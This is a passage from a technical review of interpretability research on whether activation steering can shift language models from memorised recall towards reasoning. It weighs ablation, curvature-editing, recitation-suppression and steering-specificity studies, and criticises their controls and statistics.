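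Sinii and colleagues base their version of the argument on the working assumption that a steering vector can only amplify features already in the network. If so, a vector that performs as well as full training must draw on abilities the base model already had. The small number of trained values gives the assumption some support. A vector adds the same numbers at every token of every problem, so it can hardly contain the procedure for multiplying 17 by 13, which must come from the frozen weights.

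The training method also suggests that the vector builds on ability the model already has. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and that problem doesn't change the vector. Reinforcement learning with this reward can therefore start only from problems the model sometimes gets right. The final ability need not have been fully present at the start, though, because success on easy problems can help the model solve harder ones.

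#### Who chooses the moments?

The hybrid's scores are less convincing evidence than they seem, because the reasoning-trained model is involved at every token. In the pairs with reinforcement learning, the hybrid steers only about 5 to 12% of tokens, which Venhoff and colleagues argue is too few for the vectors to supply the correct answers. But the two models agree on all the remaining tokens, so every unsteered token is also the reasoning-trained model's choice.

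In the shrimp problem, suppose the base model has correctly written that peeling takes 15 minutes and sautéing 30, but is about to give the total as 50, while the reasoning-trained model predicts 45. This disagreement triggers steering just as the base model is about to make a mistake. The vector for calculation steps doesn't contain the number 45, but it may shift the probabilities enough to move 45 from the base model's second choice to its first. The hybrid then gets the problem right partly because a better model's prediction exposed the error.

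This wouldn't explain everything, since random vectors at the same points did not help. But it does mean that the hybrid is a test of whether a base model can reason under supervision. A fairer test would switch the other model off and use a classifier trained on the base model's own activations to choose when to steer. Counting how many of the steered tokens are numbers would also help, as would measuring how much the hybrid gains if the base model writes its second choice at each disagreement.

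The base model and the hybrid were only asked to answer the question, while the reasoning-trained models were also told to reason step by step. Part of the gap may therefore come from the prompt, and the vectors may partly replace an instruction that requires no training. Giving the base model the same instruction would show how much of the 76% remains.

The result is also weaker on harder problems. The 7B and 32B pairs recovered around 90% of the gap on GSM8K but only 50 to 60% on MATH-500. Either these base models lack something that reinforcement learning adds, or they have it and a few vectors can't bring it out.

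#### A fixed direction can't choose its moments

Timing seems difficult to control with a vector alone. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) builds a direction that makes Qwen3 models check their work less often. It uses a pair of models that turn an activation into a written explanation and back. Vitenko edited the explanations to replace a predicted doubt, such as "Wait", with the next step of the solution, then averaged the resulting changes in the activation. The result is an averaged direction, although it depends on trained models.

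Adding the direction at paragraph breaks in Qwen3 1.7B shortened GSM8K answers by 46% and lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points. Accuracy fell by 3.1 points on MATH-500, and by 3 to 7 points on competition problems in models of up to 235 billion parameters. Many of the checks on easy problems were evidently unnecessary, but adding the direction removed useful ones too. A probe could predict fairly well when a useful check was about to start (AUC 0.84), yet two attempts to keep those checks didn't improve the trade-off between length and accuracy. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' view that knowing when to use a kind of reasoning is a separate skill.

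### Checks for memorised answers

If a base model saw a benchmark's solutions during training, it can already produce them. A vector that makes it write out full solutions could elicit the memorised ones as easily as a general method. Evidence that an ability was latent in the base model therefore doesn't rule out recall, and some of that evidence is what we would expect if the model had memorised the solutions.

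None of the main results compares original questions with newly altered ones or tests for changes in factual recall. Some of the studies address the problem indirectly.

| Study | Closest check | Why it leaves memory open |
|---|---|---|
| Højer and colleagues | Separate questions for building and testing the vector | They note that the models may have seen the questions in training |
| Sinii and colleagues, bias-only study | Training on GSM8K and testing on MATH, and the reverse | Both benchmarks date from 2021 |
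| Liang and colleagues | SVAMP, a set of varied word problems | The variants have also been public since 2021 |
| Venhoff and colleagues | No overlap between the vectors' training questions and MATH-500 | The base model may have seen MATH-500 earlier |

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* contains a better check, although its purpose was different. One of its six benchmarks is the AIME competition of February 2025. Qwen2.5-Math came out in September 2024, so the base model can't have learned the answers from the competition. With trained vectors at every layer, its score rose from 3.3% to 17.8%, or from 1 of the 30 problems to about 5. With full training, it solved 4.

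Stored answers are unlikely to explain that rise, so it is the best evidence here that trained vectors improve more than recall of benchmark solutions. But the rise is only about four problems, with a spread of 6.3 points between runs, and the model may have seen similar problems from earlier years. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored zero on the same competition before and after training, so the evidence comes from one model.

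Syllogisms would allow a more direct test. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* uses arguments whose logical validity and plausibility vary separately. A model that relies on world knowledge will tend to accept invalid arguments with true-sounding conclusions and reject valid ones with false-sounding conclusions. Computed steering vectors reduced this bias in some models, while others needed a method that adjusted the steering to each input. Researchers could apply a vector trained on maths to the same arguments. If the vector favours reasoning over recall, the model's judgements should depend less on whether the conclusion sounds true.

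## Can recall and reasoning be separated inside a model?

Recall and reasoning can be partly separated, but how well depends on what counts as memory. Researchers have removed most of a model's ability to recite text verbatim while leaving its logical reasoning almost intact. Fact recall is harder to separate, and reasoning often depends on it. None of the experiments shows that recall and reasoning compete, although steering a model from one towards the other relies on that assumption.

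### The premise behind steering

Steering a model from recall towards reasoning assumes that the two use at least partly different mechanisms. Hong and colleagues favour the idea of a balance between them, which adds the stronger assumption that more of one means less of the other. But a model could run separate mechanisms for both at full strength on the same question, or it could need recall to reason.

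An averaged direction can look like a balance between reasoning and recall in all of these cases. Suppose a model's activations have two independent components, one for how strongly it is reasoning and one for how strongly it is recalling. A typical reasoning question is then (1, 0) and a typical memory question is (0, 1). Their difference is r = (1, −1). A question that needs both starts at (1, 1), and adding 0.5r moves it to (1.5, 0.5). This raises reasoning and lowers recall, but only because the experimenter subtracted one from the other when building the vector. Adding (0.5, 0) instead would have strengthened reasoning without weakening recall.

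The opposite effects that Hong's group found on word problems and memory questions therefore can't show that recall and reasoning compete. In the idiom study, steering towards either one helped, and steering towards recall helped more, which is weak evidence against competition.

### Disabling one and then the other

One way to test whether recall and reasoning rely on separate parts of a model is to disable some components and measure both abilities. If this harms recall and spares reasoning, recall may just be more fragile. But if disabling other components harms reasoning and spares recall, a difference in fragility can't explain both results. Neuroscientists call this pair of results a double dissociation.

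In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) recorded which layers, attention heads and MLP neurons of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct responded differently to recall and reasoning questions. They then disabled some of these components by zeroing or replacing their activations.

| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
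| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components, same number | −2% | −2% |

Separate machinery for recall and reasoning would produce this pattern, and the random control, which most of the steering studies lack, makes a general disturbance an unlikely cause. But the experiment is very small, with only 30 prompts of each kind, so one question changes the score for its kind by 3.3 percentage points. The two large drops amount to four or five questions, and a change of 2% is less than one question. The small figures are presumably averages over repeated interventions, but Fartale and colleagues don't explain how they averaged them.

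They also don't list the components they disabled. Their analysis classed 15 of the model's 28 layers as specialised for recall, and disabling all 15 would surely have reduced recall accuracy by more than 15%. The intervention must have been narrower, and its exact scope affects what the result means.

The abstract describes a consistent pattern across the Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral families, but the set-up describes only the Qwen model, and the conclusion leaves Llama and Mistral to future work. The claim about where reasoning happens is also doubtful. According to the text, early layers mainly support recall and layers 17 to 27 concentrate on reasoning. But among the layers that kept the same specialisation across repeated analyses, only 1, 2 and 18 are listed as reasoning layers, while three of the late layers (17, 19 and 25) are listed as recall layers.

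The questions suggest that the experiment may simply have separated two processes, retrieving information from the weights and using information in the prompt. A sample recall question asks for the capital of France. Its paired reasoning question states that Paris is the French capital and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The reasoning question has 17 words, compared with 6 in the recall question, and contains its own answer. The other reasoning questions are puzzles in which the model sees a few sentences of a little-known language, such as Chickasaw, with English translations, and has to infer the grammar. In both kinds of reasoning question, everything the model needs is in the prompt. The two processes are different, but reasoning from remembered facts involves both.

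### Ranking weights by curvature

In a larger study, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire examined weights instead of activations. They looked for parts of the weights used for many texts and parts used for only a few.

Moving a trained model's weights a small distance δ in some direction raises its average loss on text by roughly ½cδ², where c is the curvature of the loss in that direction. When the curvature is high, even a small change to the weights raises the loss a lot.

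Earlier research had linked memorisation to high curvature, because a small change to the right weights can ruin a model's recitation of a passage. The relation reverses when curvature is averaged over many texts. For example, suppose a model processes 1,000 passages and uses one weight direction for all of them, with a curvature of 1 each time. The average curvature for that direction is 1. If the model uses a second direction only to recite one memorised passage, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the rest, the average is only 0.1. Researchers can therefore use low average curvature to find weights that serve only a few texts, without labelling the memorised ones.

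#### Splitting a weight matrix

Computing the full curvature of a model with billions of weights is impractical, so Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix W, they collect two averages over about 20 million tokens:

A = E[a aᵀ] and G = E[g gᵀ]

Here a is the activation entering the matrix and g is the gradient at its output, which measures how the loss would respond to a change there. Let v₁, v₂ and so on be the eigenvectors of A, which are its main directions of variation, with sizes μ₁, μ₂ and so on. Let the uᵢ be those of G, with sizes λᵢ. The matrix is then a sum of simple components:

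W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

The estimated curvature of each component is λᵢμⱼ. To edit the model, the researchers keep the highest-curvature components that together make up a set share of the total curvature, and delete the rest. For example, if λ = (4, 1) and μ = (3, 1), the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, totalling 20. With a threshold of 60%, only the first is kept.

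The researchers applied that threshold to two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo 2 7B. The ranking doesn't require examples of memorised text, but they used some to choose the layers.

#### What the edit removed

The edit reduced the share of a set of memorised training passages that the model completed word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous historical quotations, which were not used to tune the edit, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A competing method that had trained on memorised passages did nearly as well on similar passages (6.0%), but the model could still complete 60.0% of the quotations. The edit moderately increased perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, from 19.0 to 22.8.

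The effect on other abilities varied widely:

| Task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Fact questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Fact questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Facts survived much better than recited passages, and common facts survived better than rare ones. Accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%. This fits the theory, since a fact that appears in many texts should rely on more widely shared weights.

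The scores include lucky guesses, so comparing the rows takes some care. On the maths part of MMLU-Pro, the model fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, keeping 67% of its score. But guessing among ten options gives 10%, so it kept only about 43% of its margin over chance. Guessing on a true-or-false logic test gives 50%, which makes a high retained share easier to reach. Comparing subjects within MMLU-Pro avoids most of this problem, and the difference remains, with computer science going from 26.1% to 26.3% while maths fell.

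#### Why arithmetic suffers

In one GSM8K problem, the task is to find the total number of sheep in three cities. The original model calculated that the cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep, and added these to get 260. The edited model wrote exactly the same steps but got the final addition wrong, giving 220.

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. A model of this size may have memorised many sums, so that 80 + 160 is closer to a stored fact than to a calculation. Or it may calculate properly, but with precise mechanisms used only for arithmetic. In either case, the weights involved would have low average curvature, because most text contains no sums. The researchers say they can't tell from their results which explanation is right, and they accept that some low-curvature weights may hold sophisticated structure rather than memories.

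A matching example for logic is less convincing than it looks. The original model evaluated "False or not (True) and False" as true, while the edited model correctly answered false. But both wrongly evaluated the first part, "False or not (True)", as true. The edited model got the right final answer only because it then joined that result to the last "False" with "and", where the original had used "or". The evidence that logic survives the edit therefore comes from the benchmark scores rather than this example.

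The curvature ranking does not match the division that Hong and colleagues drew, although both studies used OLMo 2 7B. Hong and colleagues put GSM8K in the reasoning set and PopQA in the memory set. After the curvature edit, arithmetic and fact recall both decline while logic is preserved. If their vector marked the same boundary as the curvature ranking, GSM8K's arithmetic-heavy word problems should have fallen close to PopQA's trivia questions. The two methods evidently measure different things, even though both groups call the ends of their scale "memorisation" and "reasoning".

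### Steering against verbatim recitation

Several groups have tried changing models' activations to stop them from reciting training data. These experiments directly test whether steering can remove one kind of memory without harming anything else.

Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, asked the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B for the opening lines of 40 well-known novels. Over 100 runs, they steered the model with sparse autoencoder features, choosing the features, layer and strength at random. Weak steering had little effect. Strong steering in either direction greatly reduced the overlap with the real text, and no particular feature stood out as responsible. One steered answer to a request for the start of *Harry Potter* was set on a foggy morning in San Francisco.

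This is in effect a random-direction control for the claim that a vector suppresses memory, and the random directions also reduced recitation. A drop in recitation is therefore no evidence that a direction encodes memorisation. The side effects depended on the layer. At layer 9, strong steering brought scores on some reasoning tasks close to zero. At layer 31, scores stayed near their usual level for Boolean logic, dates, ordering objects and yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, but steering still raised the perplexity of the text by a factor of 1.8 on average.

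Recitation is easy to break partly because a passage of 48 tokens counts as recited only if every token is right. If a disturbance leaves each token correct 95% of the time, the whole passage is correct only 8.5% of the time (0.95⁴⁸). A multiple-choice answer needs only one token, so it would be correct 95% of the time. Part of the gap between 3% and 95% in the curvature study could therefore come from the scoring. Scoring is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the quotations needed only eight correct tokens, and a disturbance would have to spoil about one token in five to bring their score down to 16%.

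#### Acting only where the model recites

Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, used a more selective approach. They compared the model with a reference model that had seen the passages less often. For each token xₜ in a passage, they computed

ωₜ = log p_model(xₜ) − log p_reference(xₜ)

In one example, one model has memorised the sentence "Alice's phone number is 555-0142" and a second has not. Both models predict "is" after "phone number", so ω is near zero there. Only the first predicts the digits, so ω is large for them. In twelve combinations of model and dataset, the top 10% of tokens accounted for 30% to 89% of the total positive signal. Recitation evidently depends on some tokens much more than others, but a constant push is the same for every token.

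From the high-signal tokens they derived a direction u that detects recitation and another, v, that counteracts it. While the model runs, the correction is

h′ = h − β(uᵀh)v, but only when |uᵀh| exceeds a threshold

The reference model is no longer needed at this stage. The table shows how much the method reduced recitation and what it cost.

| Model | Recitation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small maths model with planted memorised examples | 34.6% → 0% | Accuracy 97.00% → 96.98% |
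| Pythia 2.8B | 52.9% → 6.9% | Perplexity 21.8 → 28.3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 89.3% → 7.0% | Perplexity 19.5 → 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained further on GSM8K | 99.7% → 53.8% | Task score 0.982 → 0.777 |

In the small maths model, memorisation and calculation separate almost perfectly, but the memorised examples were deliberately planted and broke the rule that the rest of the training data followed. The separation is much worse in the models trained on ordinary text, where perplexity rose by 30 to 50%.

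The GSM8K result is the most relevant to steering towards reasoning. Suppressing the recited solutions also lowered Qwen's task score, when it might instead have forced the model to work the problems out. A gentler version of the method, which acts only after two alarms in a row, kept the score at 0.940 and left recitation at 84.8%. In two smaller models trained on the same benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found slight improvements at moderate strengths, and they suggest that removing memorisation revealed a latent ability to generalise. The Qwen2.5 result suggests that this doesn't happen reliably. A model may also have learned the steps it uses on new problems from the training solutions it recites.

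### A question that needs both

Many questions require both recall and reasoning. For example, a model might be asked "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" about fictional people it learned about in training. To answer by inference, it has to recall that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen, then combine the two facts. Drew never appears in the question or the answer.

Suppose the model recalls each of two facts 80% of the time and, given both facts, combines them correctly 90% of the time. If these steps are independent, it correctly answers 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 58%, of questions that need both facts. The next table shows the effect of a steering vector that raises one ability by 10 percentage points and lowers the other by 10.

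| Steering | Recall of each fact | Combining | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 90% | 58% |
| Towards reasoning | 70% | 100% | 49% |
| Towards recall | 90% | 80% | 65% |

Answering a two-hop question takes two acts of recall and one of combination, so a model steered away from recall does worse even if its inference is perfect. Steering towards recall would therefore raise the score on a benchmark of two-hop questions, even if the benchmark is labelled as a test of reasoning. When steering does trade recall against reasoning, its effect on a score depends on what the questions require, and the same vector could help on one reasoning benchmark and hurt on another.

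Training experiments also support the idea that firmly stored facts help inference. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), a model had to combine two relations, one from A to B and one from B to C, without ever having seen A and C together in a training sequence. Its accuracy rose from 0.14 with no rote learning to 0.36 after it had thoroughly memorised the first relation, though it was still wrong most of the time.

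A model that writes out the intermediate steps can answer such a question one fact at a time. Once it has written "Drew", it needs to recall only one more fact. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves a version of this in a simplified setting. Answering a multi-hop question directly requires a larger network than answering a single-hop one, but writing out the intermediate steps removes the need for the extra size. The chain of thought in this case is a series of recalled facts.

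### Memorised answers that depend on reasoning

A model can also memorise the answer to a question it could have worked out. *MemoReason* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of bias, calls the most common explanation the Strong Parametric Shortcut Hypothesis, which holds that the model skips the necessary steps and wrongly relies on a memorised answer. If so, steering towards reasoning would restore the skipped steps.

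In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) looked inside small models to see whether they skip the steps. They trained one model from scratch on four-digit additions and another on two-hop questions like the one about Adam, and gave about 5% of the training examples wrong answers. One was 3012 + 2473 = 7143 (the correct sum is 5485). No rule produces 7143, so a model that gives it must have memorised it. By the end of training, the models reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and still solved new problems almost perfectly.

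#### The correct answer is still there

The addition model learned the rule first. After 4,000 training steps, it gave the correct sums for nearly all the corrupted examples, although it had never seen those sums. It started to memorise the wrong sums only after about 5,000 steps.

Du and colleagues then examined the finished model with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activation into next-token scores as if it came from the last layer. For the corrupted examples, they checked how often the top-scoring token was the first digit of the correct sum and how often it was the first digit of the memorised sum.

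| Layer | Correct first digit | Memorised first digit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 50% | About 10% |
| 3 (last) | About 0% | About 100% |

The model had apparently computed the right answer and then overridden it. There is weaker evidence for the same conclusion in the two-hop model, where a probe at layer 5 identified the correct person for over 30% of the corrupted questions, compared with 5% by chance.

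#### Breaking the computation

A leftover correct answer might play no part in producing the memorised one. To test this, Du and colleagues removed the intermediate person ("Drew" in the example) from the two-hop model's activations by erasing the directions from which a probe could read the name. If the model had simply linked the whole question to a wrong name, it shouldn't need Drew to produce that answer.

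Removing the intermediate person substantially lowered the probability of the memorised answer, especially at layer 2. The effect was smaller than on new questions, where the model needs that person to reach the answer. The controls were removing a random direction and removing the average of the intermediate people. The components that mattered for memorised answers also overlapped heavily with, and seemed to include most of, those that mattered for inference.

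In the addition model, the researchers traced memorisation to small exceptions in neurons that otherwise follow a regular pattern. One neuron responded strongly to sums in certain ranges. After the model memorised the wrong answer 6108 for 3536 + 4028, the neuron's activation on that example fell from 2.07 to 0.18, but the rest of its pattern stayed largely the same.

#### A one-way dependence

These results count against a clean split between recall and reasoning, since steering that damages the reasoning steps would also damage some memorised answers. But the dependence is mostly one-way. The addition model needed its machinery for addition to recall the exceptions it had memorised, but it could add without them. When Du and colleagues replaced the MLP activations in the model's higher layers with those from before it had memorised anything, the model lost the memorised answers but still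 solved new problems.

In the curvature study, Merullo and colleagues found something similar in an image classifier trained with 10% random labels. Before they removed the low-curvature components, the classifier gave the true label for 10.5% of the mislabelled training images. Afterwards it did so for 66.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

Together these experiments suggest the most plausible way steering could move a model from a memorised answer to a computed one. The computed answer may already be present, in which case a vector would only have to weaken the override, not start any reasoning. A small steering vector might then be enough, and it would work better at the later layers, where the override happens, than at the layers where the two sets of questions look most different.

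The evidence for this comes from very small language models with four and eight layers, trained on a single task with planted errors. When a large model has memorised a correct solution, recall and reasoning don't conflict, and the model may never have learned the general method for a hard problem. Du and colleagues also looked only at the first token of answers given without written steps, so their results don't show what happens during a long chain of thought.

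### Thinking helps models remember

Three studies from 2026 found that letting a model reason before it answers makes it better at trivia. If reasoning and recall competed, reasoning first should make the model worse at trivia, or at least no better.

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested reasoning-trained models with their reasoning on and with an empty reasoning section. Natural Questions and TriviaQA are both sets of factual questions.

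| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2% → 60.1% | 24.6% → 30.7% | 25.9% → 80.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 41.4% → 55.1% | 23.1% → 28.0% | 71.6% → 85.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 11.8% → 12.7% | 6.8% → 7.4% | 65.5% → 64.9% |

Reasoning added about 14 points on TriviaQA in the two larger models. Olmo gained as much on TriviaQA as on MATH. The smallest model gained very little on either kind of question.

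#### Stored facts that a model can't retrieve

These gains could come from models deducing answers from other things they know. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by first checking whether a model had stored each fact. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counts as having stored a fact if it can supply the fact when given the original text leading up to it. It counts as knowing the fact only if it correctly answers four separate questions, two of which reverse the fact. For example, a model should be able to say where the band Oasis played their first gig, and which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

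GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. The definitions exaggerate this gap, because a fact counts as stored if it passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. If every test had a 90% pass rate and the results were independent, 99% of facts would count as stored and only 66% as known. Part of the gap is real, though, since GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions about stored facts and 74% of reversed ones. Calderon and colleagues found that models could pick the reversed answer from a list just as well as the direct one, so the association is stored but hard to retrieve. This contradicts Nabi's description of the asymmetry as a sign that models store facts in one direction only.

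The comparison with thinking is more secure because the criterion stays the same. In the models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts it hadn't stored. If thinking mainly worked by deduction, it should help with missing facts too. Calderon and colleagues concede that a model lacking a fact may also lack the premises for deducing it, but their facts are simple enough that retrieval is the better explanation.

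#### Why extra text helps

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated how thinking helps by first replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. On EntityQuestions, which uses simple templates, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the model seems to benefit from the extra tokens, each of which gives it another pass through its layers. On SimpleQA, the benefit declined once the repeated text exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

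The content of the reasoning also helps. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning, but got it right after listing the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. Recalling related facts apparently makes the right one easier to retrieve.

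A false fact in the reasoning makes a wrong answer more likely. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Some of this gap probably arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between answers to the same question.

Training can improve recall further. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B on trivia with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, and its TriviaQA accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Its reasoning became only slightly longer, and the model often stated the right answer sooner. It is unclear whether the model learned to reason better or only to recall better. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) should help to separate these two explanations, because it trains models on single facts without letting them write any reasoning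 steps.

#### What this means for a reasoning direction

All three studies show that written thinking and fact recall work together. They provide little evidence on whether recall and reasoning compete within a single pass through the layers. A good part of the benefit comes from text that contains no reasoning, and a model could gain from extra tokens while still trading off recall against reasoning at each one.

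They do imply, however, that if Hong and colleagues' vector makes models think the way reasoning-trained models do, adding it should improve their scores on memory questions. But when Hong and colleagues subtracted the vector, scores on the memory half of MMLU-Pro rose. The vector therefore probably doesn't induce this kind of thinking, though their base models may instead resemble R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, which gained almost nothing from thinking before it answered trivia questions.

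### Which kinds of memory come apart from reasoning

The answer differs for each of the senses in which researchers use the word "memory".

| Study | Kind of memory | Kind of reasoning | Do they come apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fartale and colleagues | Recalling a fact | Using information in the prompt | Yes, in both directions, on 60 prompts |
| Merullo and colleagues | Reciting text | Logic | Yes, almost completely |
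| Merullo and colleagues | Recalling a fact | Logic | Partly |
| Merullo and colleagues | Recalling a fact | Arithmetic | No, both decline |
| Suri and colleagues | Reciting text | Logic | Yes at a late layer, with random features |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reciting text | Maths problems | Yes in a small model, only partly in Qwen2.5 7B |
| Du and colleagues | Wrong answers to particular training examples | Addition and two-hop inference | One way only |
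| Gekhman, Calderon, and Ma and Hewitt | Recalling a fact | Thinking before answering | No, thinking helps recall |

The best evidence that recall and reasoning can be separated concerns verbatim recitation, the narrowest sense of recall. *Measuring AI Reasoning* reserves the word "memorisation" for this near-exact retrieval of a token sequence, and warns against treating every correct recall as memorisation. Success in removing recitation is weak evidence about a vector built from trivia questions, because a model can answer those in any wording.

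Models can lose some of their stored facts and still reason about information in the prompt. But when they have to supply the facts themselves, their reasoning depends on recall, so steering them away from recall should harm it. GSM8K problems include the facts needed but require arithmetic, which the curvature edit damaged even more than fact recall. A vector that improves GSM8K scores might therefore do so by helping the model recall sums.

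Hong and colleagues use "memory" to mean a failure to generalise from familiar problems to altered ones, and none of these studies tests that. Du's experiments come closest, because they concern answers that a model memorised for particular questions instead of working them out. The model did the calculation whether or not it had memorised the example, but on memorised examples it then gave a different answer. It therefore wasn't switching between a memory mode and a reasoning mode.

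## What does a changed answer prove about the computation behind it?

A changed answer proves little beyond the fact that a vector influences a model's output. To show that steering makes a model reason, researchers also need evidence that the effect depends on this particular vector, and that the steered model reaches its answers the same way it does when it reasons without steering. No study of steering between recall and reasoning provides evidence of that second point, but experiments on other tasks show how researchers could look for it.

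### Three claims of increasing strength

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Steering changes the output | Different scores on questions that played no part in choosing the vector, layer or strength |
| The direction is specific | Other vectors of the same length, tuned in the same way, have much less effect |
| The steered model computes as it does when it reasons unaided | Later layers use the altered activation as they use the model's own |

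A small change can be enough to alter a model's output. The vector that Sinii and colleagues trained at Qwen's last layer raised maths scores mainly by making "To" a more likely first word.

*Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) adds reasoning vectors from language models to models that also process images. Average accuracy rose from 66.6% to 68.3% in Qwen2.5-VL and from 67.8% to 69.0% in InternVL2.5. Random vectors of the same length gave 66.4% and 66.1%, respectively. The gains are small, but they are evidence of specificity because an arbitrary disturbance is unlikely to explain them.

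Even a vector that clearly outperforms random ones may contain parts that do nothing. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove this for small pushes. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in an activation into a change in next-token scores. If J ignores some vector v₀, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

and the vectors v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the output. Take the simplified model in which one number stands for figures and the other for inference, and r = (4, 1). If the output depends only on the first number, then J = (1, 0), and steering with r has exactly the same effect as steering with (4, 0). The experiment would succeed, and the inference part of the vector would have contributed nothing.

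Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared vectors from two methods, difference in means and PCA, for five traits such as formality. The vectors had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet the steered texts scored much the same. This is weaker evidence than the proof, because two vectors that barely change the text would also produce similar scores.

### An edit that a model computes with

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, give a clear example of a model computing from an altered activation. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves, so the model has to keep track of it. They then flipped the model's internal value for this bit without changing the written text.

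Changing an intermediate value and then varying the next step can test whether a model computes from that value. Suppose a model has written an intermediate total of 15, and an experimenter changes its internal value for that total to 20. A model that computes from the internal value would give 50 if the next step is to add 30, and 40 if the next step is to double the total. A vector that merely pushed the model towards "50" would produce the right answer for the addition but not for the doubling.

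In two versions of the task, the model's predicted next state followed from the edited value 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for control edits elsewhere in the activation. When the researchers changed the next move, the predicted state changed to match. Mistral 7B gave similar results.

They also steered the Qwen model with a function vector, which is the sum of the average outputs of a few influential attention heads. It produced the target state 64% of the time. The two methods made very different changes inside the model, although they seem similar from the answers alone. The median cosine similarity between the two changes was 0.25, and at most 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the part of the activation that held the bit. The function vector did not write the new value directly, though later layers might still convert one change into the other.

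### Comparing steering with the model's own activations

Shih and colleagues then asked whether steering recreates an activation the model produces on its own. They gave a model ten examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word. In a second version, they shuffled the translations so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Steering on the shuffled prompt can restore the right answer. They tested translation in Llama 3.1 8B and changing verbs to the past tense in Qwen2.5 7B, with 64 new prompts for each.

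If steering recreates the natural activation, copying that activation from the correct prompt into the shuffled one at the steered layer should also restore the answer. The steering vector should still work when scaled down to the size of the natural difference between the two activations. The table shows how strongly each intervention favoured the right answer over an alternative. A score of 1 is the effect of copying the natural activation at the steered layer and every later layer, which produced the right answer on all 64 prompts in both models.

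| Intervention | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation, copied at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector, full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Another task's vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Neither prediction held. The vectors worked only at full strength, where they were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as long as the typical natural difference. The steered models reached the right answer from activations quite unlike those they normally produce at that layer.

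The last two rows also show why random vectors are not always a strict enough control. In Qwen, the random vector had only a third of the function vector's effect, which suggests that the direction matters. But a vector for a different task worked at least as well as the past-tense vector. The effect was specific to the task's own vector only in Llama.

The researchers ran two further experiments to test what the vector does after it enters the model. In the first, they added the vector and then subtracted it at a later layer. Its task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted it late in the network (block 18 at the earliest), so the model had not quickly turned the vector into a lasting state of its own. In the second, they changed which of two labels stood for the correct answer. The unsteered models mostly followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not change to match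 them, so the vector doesn't carry a general signal for "correct answer".

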